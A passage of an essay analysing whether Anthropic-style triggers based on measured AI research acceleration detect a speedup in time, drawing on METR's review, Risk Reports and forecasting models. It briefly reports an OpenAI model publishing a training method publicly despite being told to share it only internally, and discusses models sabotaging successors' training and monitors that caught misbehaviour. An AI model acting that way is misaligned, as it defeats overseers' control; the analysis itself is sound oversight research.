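where σ is the typical error in a single score, tᵢ is the date of each model and t̄ is the average date. For n models spaced d months apart, this becomes (σ / d) × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))). Because n enters almost as a cube, a short record gives a very poor estimate and a somewhat longer one gives a much better estimate.

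Suppose a developer finishes a model every two months and has long improved by 14 ECI points a year. On the day of one release, its pace doubles to 28. Epoch AI's intervals for individual models are often 5 to 9 points wide, so it is reasonable to assume a typical error of 2 points. The table shows how well the developer could estimate its new pace from the models finished since the jump, counting the one released that day.

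| Months since the jump | Models | Standard error, points per year | Typical 95% interval for the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8.5 | 0.8× to 3.2× |
| 6 | 4 | 5.4 | 1.2× to 2.8× |
| 8 | 5 | 3.8 | 1.5× to 2.5× |
| 12 | 7 | 2.3 | 1.7× to 2.3× |

After four months, the data are still compatible with no speedup. After six months, the developer has about a three in four chance of finding a statistically clear rise. Even after a full year, it cannot tell whether the pace is slightly above or slightly below the trigger.

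Real estimates look worse than the example. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers about a year, is 1.9× with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 2.8×, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Three complications missing from the example help explain why.

The developer doesn't know when the jump happened. An analyst who knew the date, and exactly where the old trend stood that day, could draw the new line from that point and reach in four months the precision the table gives for six. Without the date, the analyst tries several possible breaks and is tempted to report the most striking, so they should demand stronger evidence to avoid false alarms. If they require a rise of three standard errors instead of two, it takes eight months instead of six to have a three in four chance of detection.

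Anthropic ran into this problem in April 2026, when it first used the method on Claude Mythos Preview. It fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its later ones, placing the break at each of the three models before the newest. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, so whether it had doubled depended on where the break was placed. Anthropic also repeated the analysis as it would have looked at each past release, to check whether every new model seems like a break when it first appears. This is a sensible check, but it can't show whether a new trend will last.

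A break in a trend can be hard to date even more than a year later. Using data that run to at least November 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, but in October 2024. A developer watching closely might have noticed either change much sooner. Still, these are two respectable measures of what may be the same event, and the results differ by six months on its date and by more than a factor of two on its size.

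Fewer models also mean a longer wait. Anthropic excludes from its trend any model that doesn't beat its previous best, so even a busy release schedule may yield few usable points. If the developer in the example had a new best model only every four months, it would need about eight months, and 16 months of progress, to see a clear doubling. Unreleased models can fill some of the gaps. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, while including the company's recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7× to 1.9×. It is hard to tell a single step from a lasting rise in pace until several more models arrive, and outsiders usually wait longer for those than the developer does.

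Benchmarks also change. Once models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, the test can't be used to distinguish good models from better ones, and analysts need harder tests that few older models have taken. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score much less certain, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have raised or lowered it. The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect whether a model appears to be above the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of the public ECI, while Anthropic's version put it above the trend.

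Epoch AI found a milder version of the same disagreement among four measures of capability. It fitted several kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and one didn't. The problem is probably growing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the typical error in a score doubled to 4 points, the developer in the example would need ten months instead of six to see a clear rise, and would make 20 months of progress in that time.

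### A warning at 2× for a danger at 3×

One response is to set the trigger below the dangerous level, so that some delay is acceptable. Tom Davidson's research note for Forethought, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), takes this approach. It sets the danger level at AI that could triple the pace of software progress, which means improvements in algorithms, data and the tools around a model, excluding gains from extra chips. Davidson thinks this would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. He proposes that developers pause when they see the pace of software progress double, unless strong protections are already in place.

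The warning sign is met when a developer makes three years of software progress, at the 2020–2023 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. If the computing power a company needs to train a given model used to halve every year, this means an eightfold reduction in 18 months. Davidson chose a long period so that a lucky run would be less likely to trigger the warning, and wants developers to measure progress every two months. If AI is very probably the cause, luck is less of a worry, and one year of progress in six months is enough.

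Davidson also proposes that if a developer sees three years of progress in 18 months, it should pause at least until it works out whether AI was responsible. This is useful because uncertainty about the cause then prolongs the pause, whereas under most triggers it would delay the start.

Davidson's warning sign counts only software progress, so it is more sensitive than a direct comparison with Anthropic's trigger suggests. Anthropic's example of a doubled rate is an 81-fold scaleup in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three baseline years of software progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. On these numbers, Anthropic's trigger would apply at the pace Davidson considers dangerous, and his warning would come at about 1.5× on Anthropic's scale. The comparison is rough because the two baselines differ, and a developer could also speed up by buying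 more chips.

How much warning the developer gets from observed acceleration depends on how quickly the pace of research rises. Suppose the pace climbs steadily from 1× to 3× over two years, passing 2× after 12 months. With a steady rise, the average pace over a window equals the pace at its midpoint, so the developer sees the doubling half a window late.

| Window | Pace when the doubling shows | Warning before 3× |
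|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.25× | 9 months |
| 12 months | 2.5× | 6 months |
| 18 months | 2.75× | 3 months |

Measuring every two months can shorten the warning by up to two months. If the climb takes one year instead of two, the six-month window gives three months' warning, the 12-month window gives none, and the 18-month window shows a doubling only after the pace has passed 3×.

If the pace of progress suddenly jumps to 3×, no window gives any warning. By the formula, the 18-month version is met nine months after the jump, when the developer has made 27 months of software progress. The six-month version is met three months after the jump, when the developer has made nine months of progress. Forethought acknowledges this weakness and pairs the sign with a test of what new models can do.

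### Whether a developer could notice sooner

A developer can estimate its pace from its most recent models without waiting to complete a year at double speed, just as a driver can tell that a car is going 100 kilometers an hour without traveling for an hour. This is a good objection to the simplest formula, since the minimum of (k − 1)W results from requiring a full window.

The time saved by using the slope depends on what the developer has to establish. The table uses the earlier example, with a model every two months and an error of 2 points. A result counts as clear when the expected gap exceeds two standard errors. Each cell gives the months since the jump, followed by the progress made by then, measured in baseline months.

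| New pace | Full 12-month window | Slope clearly above baseline | Slope clearly more than doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 (24) | 6 (12) | Never |
| 3× | 6 (18) | 4 (12) | 6 (18) |
| 5× | 3 (15) | 2 (10) | 2 (10) |

If the developer acts once its pace is clearly above the baseline, it acts sooner in every case and saves half the time when the pace has doubled. If it requires clear evidence of more than a doubling, it saves no time when the pace has tripled and could wait forever when the pace has exactly doubled. These are best cases because they assume a well-known baseline and stable benchmarks, yet 10 to 12 months of progress still pass before the earliest clear result.

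A gradual rise gives the developer more calendar time, but its early part is very hard to detect. In the two-year climb from 1× to 3×, the first six months bring only about six weeks of extra progress. That is less than 2 ECI points, or about the error in a single score. A slope fitted to the last six months of scores measures roughly the pace of three months earlier, so it lags while the pace keeps rising.

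A developer could act on even weaker evidence, for instance whenever the last six months of scores can't rule out a doubling. In the example, this rule would catch a real doubling within six months almost every time, but it would also give a false alarm about one time in four when the pace hadn't changed. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", allows such a rule, but the policy doesn't specify how confident the company must be. Two careful analysts with the same scores could therefore disagree for several months about whether the trigger had been met, and both could be following the policy.

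## Whether the next model is already built by the time the speedup is seen

The second premise is that development continues while a developer waits for evidence of a speedup. In practice, generations of models overlap. While most staff are learning to use the current model, others are choosing methods for the next one, and its training may start before anyone can tell how much the current model has sped up research. Even a slow trigger could apply in time if the developer studied each model's effect on research for a year before starting the next.

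METR spent 11 weeks between August and October investigating Anthropic, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The data Anthropic shared included forecasts of a future model's metrics, according to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes. So the company was already predicting how another model would perform while METR was still working out the effect of the existing ones.

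### A hypothetical calendar

Suppose a developer finishes a major model every six months, with smaller updates in between, so it gets a new benchmark score every two months. Training and testing a model takes three months once the methods are fixed. All the dates below are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The developer finishes Model A, and staff start using it |
| March 1 | Most teams rely on A, and the pace of research doubles |
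| April 1 | The developer fixes the methods for Model B and starts training it |
| June 1 | Methods found since March begin to reach finished models |
| July 1 | The developer finishes B, and staff switch to it |
| October 1 | The developer fixes the methods for Model C and starts training it |
| December 1 | The faster pace is clear in the scores, and the trigger applies |
| January 1, 2028 | The developer finishes C |

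A developer that gets a score every two months needs six months, from June to December, to see a clear doubling. By December, its staff have used B for five months, and C is two thirds of the way through training.

Model C gains more from the speedup than model B, because six months of faster research went into C and only one month went into B. The trigger doesn't apply to B at all, and it applies to C when a month of training is left.

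Three intervals determine when the trigger applies: adoption (a), the time from fixed methods to a finished model (m), and detection (d). The trigger applies a + m + d months after the developer finishes Model A (here, 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 months). If major models come less than 11 months apart, Model B is already finished by then. Because the developer starts training Model B three months (m) before finishing it, the trigger applies before that training starts only if the models come more than a + 2m + d = 14 months apart.

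| Case | a, m, d (months) | B is complete if the gap is under | B's training hasn't begun if the gap is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar above | 2, 3, 6 | 11 months | 14 months |
| Staff adopt A in two weeks | ½, 3, 6 | 9½ months | 12½ months |
| The pace triples, so it shows sooner | 2, 3, 4 | 9 months | 12 months |
| Slow adoption, long training, a full year of scores | 5, 6, 12 | 23 months | 29 months |
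| Fast adoption, one month of training, a fivefold jump | ½, 1, 2 | 3½ months | 4½ months |

With six months between models, the premise fails only in the last case, where the trigger applies about six weeks before the developer starts training B. Even six weeks is a slight overestimate, because a developer whose research had sped up fivefold would probably have its next model ready sooner.

### How close together real models come

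Anthropic's recent models have come much less than 11 months apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7, and the upgraded Mythos 5 launched nine weeks later, on June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) already mentions more capable models coming in the following months.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that it doesn't plan to release. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a Risk Report published on August 14, which covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic therefore probably had a stronger model within about five weeks of launching Mythos 5. It released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, five months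 after Mythos 5, with version 5.1 in between.

These dates support the premise, but they measure the gap between generations imprecisely, because some releases are upgrades with little new research and a company can develop several models in parallel. When two models come out nine weeks apart, the developer must have settled much of the second before the first could contribute to it. As with B in the calendar, the next model may well be complete by the time the speedup is visible yet have benefited little from it, so the model after that is the greater concern.

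Staff can also use a model long before the public does, so a developer that dated adoption from public release would date it too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. On July 20 the model was still in limited internal use, about two months after OpenAI had announced one of the model's mathematical results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that before release, the models had already helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

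### How often developers have to report

Formal reports add further delay. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The August report's cutoff date was a month before publication. If that gap is typical and staff start using a model the day after a cutoff, that report would come out a month later without covering the model, and the next could take another six months. Up to seven months could therefore pass between the start of internal use and a published assessment, which is longer than a whole model generation in the calendar.

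The policy has a faster rule for internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those in earlier reports. The rule covers, at a minimum, any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of determining that the rule applies, but that determination may come some time after staff start using the model. A model that doubles the pace of research while people still direct the work might not qualify automatically.

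External review takes even longer. Under version 3.1, outside reviewers are asked to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR (2026) published its review of the February report on May 8, more than two months after February ended. It published its review of the August report on November 5, 12 weeks after the report and 16 weeks after the July cutoff. The August review was part of a much larger investigation, so a routine review could be quicker. But Mythos 5.2 was released only four days after METR published its view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

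### What a delay costs if gains compound

In the examples so far, the new pace is constant. If better AI keeps making AI research faster, more progress could happen in each month of delay than in the month before.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine an extreme version of this for the research organization Forethought. In their scenario, AI takes over all AI research and improves its own software. The improved AI then does better research, so progress keeps accelerating without extra chips. This acceleration is harder to sustain because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more effort.

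Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a parameter called r to express which force is stronger. Suppose the software becomes twice as good. The same chips now provide twice as much research labor, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. But further improvements are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. The parameter r is p / β, and each doubling of software takes

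2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, doublings come faster and faster. If it is below 1, they slow down, even though AI is doing the research. At exactly 1, the pace is constant.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress will keep accelerating, at least at first, after AI takes over the research.

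The table shows how many times software efficiency doubles during a six-month delay. It assumes that efficiency ordinarily doubles every six months, which is Eth and Davidson's estimate for language models, and that p is 0.3, so doubling research labor raises the pace by 23%.

| r | Research starts at 2× | Research starts at 5× | Research starts at 8× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
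| 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.0 | No limit |

At twice the ordinary pace, r makes little difference, with software becoming between 3.4 and 4.5 times as efficient during the delay across the range of r. Compounding is therefore a weak argument against a delay of a few months after the pace doubles, as in Anthropic's trigger.

At eight times the ordinary pace, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the pace when AI takes over research completely, the gain in software efficiency depends heavily on r. Software becomes about 21 times as efficient if r is 0.4 and nearly 600 times as efficient if r is 1.2. If r is 3.6, the formula gives infinite progress after about five and a half months. The full model avoids this impossible result by lowering r as software approaches physical limits. At five times the ordinary pace, the level in OpenAI's lagging indicator,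 the range is from about 10 to about 250 times as efficient.

After the delay, r also affects how much time a developer has to test each new model. When r is below 1, research slows as the easy improvements run out, so a developer that starts its safeguards late gradually gets more time. When r is above 1, the time between models shrinks, so more of them are built in the same six months. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 40% chance that AI will compress at least three years of progress into four months or less. A trigger that needed six months of scores could miss such a period entirely.

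All of this is quite speculative. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. It also describes AI that has replaced every human researcher. While people still do much of the work, better software adds less research labor, and compounding is weaker than in the 2× column. But a better AI model may take over tasks that its predecessor couldn't do, which would raise the pace in a way r doesn't capture. Their calculation also holds computing power constant, while developers keep buying chips.

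### What one model can pass on to the next

The delay would matter even without compounding if the current model had a hidden flaw, because a model that writes training code, prepares data and runs safety tests has some influence on its successor. Anthropic's policy describes the risk that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies might be able to manipulate the training and deployment of their successors. If safeguards begin only after the successor is complete, the developer has to look for inherited problems, perhaps with tests that the flawed model helped to write.

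Anthropic examined this possibility in its risk report on Mythos Preview, which lists the training data of future models as one pathway to harm. It found that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behavior came closest to what was intended. No developer has reported a model that deliberately corrupted its successor, but the concern is that one could.

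A harmless episode at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to take research back. In an internal test, the long-running model found a better way to train a small language model and posted the method to a public contest, although OpenAI had told it to share the result only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and a series of later record entries built on it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Similarly, a developer can stop using a model in an afternoon, but it would need much longer to remove the model's ideas from the work that people and other models have since built on them.

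Besides its research trigger, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for opportunities for sabotage, which depends on how much access and responsibility AI systems have. The policy calls for a safety argument as soon as such sabotage becomes plausible, which could well be before any speedup is visible. But Anthropic expects the first such arguments to rest mainly on what models can't do, and faster research would weaken those arguments.

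### What late safeguards can still do

Defenders of triggers based on observed acceleration can reply that a late trigger can still be useful. In the calendar, C is still in training when the trigger applies, and a developer can add safeguards partway through.

OpenAI added safeguards in August 2026, while Astra was still in development. It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, it monitored all other use with tools as well. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying, and if they can't rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI also began applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, but OpenAI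 didn't have to abandon Astra and start again. Astra had launched by September 11, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). That was five weeks after OpenAI said it would slow the model's development.

This is good evidence that safeguards can work when a developer adds them midway, but weaker evidence for a trigger based on pace. OpenAI acted on the Hugging Face incident and on early evidence about Astra, then an upcoming model. Both warnings came while OpenAI could still change the training. A measured speedup may come only after the developer has finished the model.

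A developer can also improve a finished model. When OpenAI's long-running model behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed, the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When OpenAI then recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This worked partly because only a limited group had been using the model, and it would be harder after five months of use throughout a company.

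Or the developer can decide not to release the model. OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model in late September because of safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow research if staff keep using the model internally.

A late trigger also covers every later model. In the calendar, it misses B and most of C's training but covers D, E and F completely. If danger rises gradually with capability, those models pose more risk than B does, and the safeguards keep most of their benefit. This reply is persuasive at 2×, where each generation is a moderate step. It is much less persuasive at 8× with r above 1, because the models the trigger misses might already be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

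Chips and training time limit how large a step can be. Eth and Davidson conclude that both limits would slow progress but that developers could plausibly work around them. If software becomes four times as efficient, a developer can train a model like the last one in about three weeks instead of three months, or spend the full three months on a better one. It can't get the full benefit of both, so long training runs limit how quickly capability rises. But they also delay the trigger, because new scores arrive less often. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

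Security for stored weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is useful whenever it starts. Suppose the risk of theft is 1% a month without stronger security. If the developer in the calendar strengthens its security on December 1, five months after finishing B, there is about a 5% chance that someone has already stolen B. Otherwise, the new security protects B and every later model from then on.

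Logs are different because a developer can't create them after the fact. If it starts keeping complete logs in December, it can watch what B does from then on, but it can't reconstruct every change A made to B's training code in the spring, which is the record it would most want if B began to behave strangely.

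## What was measured at Anthropic and OpenAI, and when

In October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models began to rise about twice as fast as before. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. These thirteen months are the best available test of the argument about delay, because during that time Anthropic published several assessments of its own speed and let METR examine its internal data. The test is imperfect because people who have studied the scores disagree about how much of the rise AI caused.

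### Anthropic's assessments in the first half of 2026

In February 2026, about four months after the faster trend began, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its research thresholds. Anthropic's Risk Report that month argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence: internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

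In its original review, METR raised the significant objection that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, which a test of pace is meant to detect. METR also considered the survey weak evidence because few people took part, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It also asked Anthropic to report evidence that could serve as a leading indicator.

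In staff surveys, heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, reported a median speedup of 2× and a mean of more than 3×, according to a thread quoted by the forum user wunan. Wunan doubts the figures because people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, staff reported a 4× gain in productivity.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains what a literal fourfold productivity gain would mean. Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

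Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, compares the figure with 2021–2024 and calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree.

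Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress, which the company had measured directly only once. Its April analysis of Mythos Preview put the new trend at between 1.86 and 4.3 times the old one. Six months after the trend changed, Anthropic's data were therefore compatible with either a doubling or a much larger increase.

### The August Risk Report and its early warning threshold

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on August 14, covered February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude now wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's review, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research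 at "low" but was noticeably less confident in it, because models had saturated the company's best task-based tests.

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97×, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

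METR's suggestion seems right. Anthropic has no method that can distinguish a speedup of 1.97 from one of 2, so a reader told only that the speedup was below 2 would have wrongly thought it was well short of the threshold.

An early warning threshold is a level that a developer expects to reach before serious danger arrives, so that it has time to respond. For automated research, the threshold appears to be a doubling of the pace of progress, since Anthropic compared its own speedup with that figure. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to be crossed while risk is still low. Anthropic may therefore have crossed it at least a month before publishing a report that placed the company below it.

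Two later estimates were below April's entire range. Anthropic publishes a system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, with each major release. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, put the speedup at 1.5× or more, and the card for a model in the smaller Haiku line put it at about 1.7×, according to Mowshowitz. Research at Anthropic probably hadn't slowed down, so the difference more likely comes from which models the analysts included and how they drew the trend lines.

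### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, is the most thorough outside study of the question so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny. They reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Lorica adds that they saw employee surveys.

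Brinsa reports that they dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which let them put unreleased and public models on the same timeline. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark analysis but have to trust METR on much of the rest.

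Bot Mutiny gives the main results, all relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment, including redacted evidence | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

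The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The wider range comes from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. If a model goes from solving 60% of a set of tasks to solving 80%, how much it has improved depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are than the others. Analysts have to make an assumption about this to place models on a scale, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

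The 1.4× estimate is harder to interpret. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and be a reason to doubt the doubling. Another is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case a comparison with those developers might understate the doubling.

All of these estimates concern well-specified tasks with answers that a computer or a person can grade. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that performance on such tasks overstates what models can do at work. Naam estimated from benchmark trends how long a task models can complete 80% of the time, then compared that length with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-implied length was 33 times what OpenAI observed and 41 times what Google observed.

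A constant gap wouldn't affect estimates of pace, because both measures would grow at the same rate. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents can handle grew more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. If the same is true at Anthropic, its models' usefulness for research may have improved less than AECI suggests.

### From METR's estimate to Anthropic's determination

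The same week METR published its study, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and hadn't seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already met it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that METR's results satisfy both of the threshold's main conditions, a doubled pace and a plausible link to AI.

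This reading is reasonable but depends on the baseline. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that replots METR's chart, puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. Anthropic's policy uses the company's fastest extended period of progress as the baseline, whereas METR used the average over 19 months that may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the speedup would be 1.6×. The policy also requires judging whether the trend is likely to lead to still greater acceleration, which past scores alone can't show.

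Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with much of what METR had found. In a post that Brinsa cites from the Associated Press, he acknowledged that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. He defended the redactions, saying they protected details that could help other developers go faster. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei had already called on the industry to slow down, naming AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

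Anthropic made its determination on November 10, five days after METR's report, and based it partly on what it expected of future models. The determination requires Anthropic to report and obtain outside review, but doesn't automatically stop development.

Relying on expectations is awkward because informed people outside the company had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speedup of 1.15× to 1.3× for the year. METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. A developer using those forecasts in January would have seen no reason to act early.

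### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It also thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, when the trend changed.

The 80% applies to the increase in pace. At 1.9×, the increase is 0.9. AI would account for about 0.7 of that, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7×. Under Anthropic's wording, the whole increase counts as long as AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it. A stricter trigger that required AI alone to double the pace would be met only at a total pace of 2.25×.

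METR had no decisive evidence of how much AI contributed to the acceleration, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic's staff had no consensus either. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

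Cotra connects what staff report about their own work with the pace of AI progress. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and chips matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor. Cotra gets a range of 4× to 9× under various reasonable assumptions, then raises the estimate to about 10× because ideas get harder to find when research moves faster.

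The model also works in reverse, converting a labor speedup of L into an overall pace of (1 + √L) / 2. The table applies this formula to three sets of reports from Anthropic's staff. The last set comes from informal Slack polls in October 2026, in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal AI model made them.

| Staff reports | Speedup in their own work | Implied pace of algorithmic progress | Implied overall pace |
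|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | 12× | 3.5× | 2.2× |

These reports are weak evidence because different people answered different questions, and METR considers the Slack polls very loose evidence. If people overstated the last figure twofold, the implied overall pace would be 1.7×. But the model shows how staff could feel twelve times faster while the company's models improved only twice as fast. It also suggests that AI contributed little when the trend changed in October 2025 and a lot a year later, which agrees with METR's account.

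That account is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's scores, which fit a single straight line reasonably well since October 2025. If AI added little in late 2025 and about 0.7 by October 2026, the total pace should have climbed steadily through the year, unless whatever caused the first increase faded as AI's contribution grew. That could have happened if, for instance, a new training method brought large gains for a few months and then smaller ones. With so few models, the scores may also be too noisy to show a gradual climb. METR may have seen evidence that settles the point, but its reasons for giving AI such a large share are redacted.

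### Late reasoning training, or one larger model

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, argues that Anthropic's acceleration may have had nothing to do with AI doing research. The best ECI score across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That change came mostly from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and the scores have since risen in a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

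On this view, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, when it began large-scale training of models to reason. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's acceleration, the industry's frontier should have sped up twice by now, to about four times its original rate, but it hasn't.

Epoch AI has found evidence that reasoning training can have an effect this large. Reasoning models show a one-time jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as other models'. Industry-wide figures can also obscure differences between companies, as Todd shows with revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic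 tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total rose.

METR accepts part of nostalgebraist's argument, since it thinks non-AI factors influenced the acceleration of late 2025, but the two disagree about what kept the pace high in 2026. One weakness in nostalgebraist's argument is the timing. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reasoning mode, in February 2025, eight months before the break, so the argument only works if the company scaled up this kind of training much later than it adopted it. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it.

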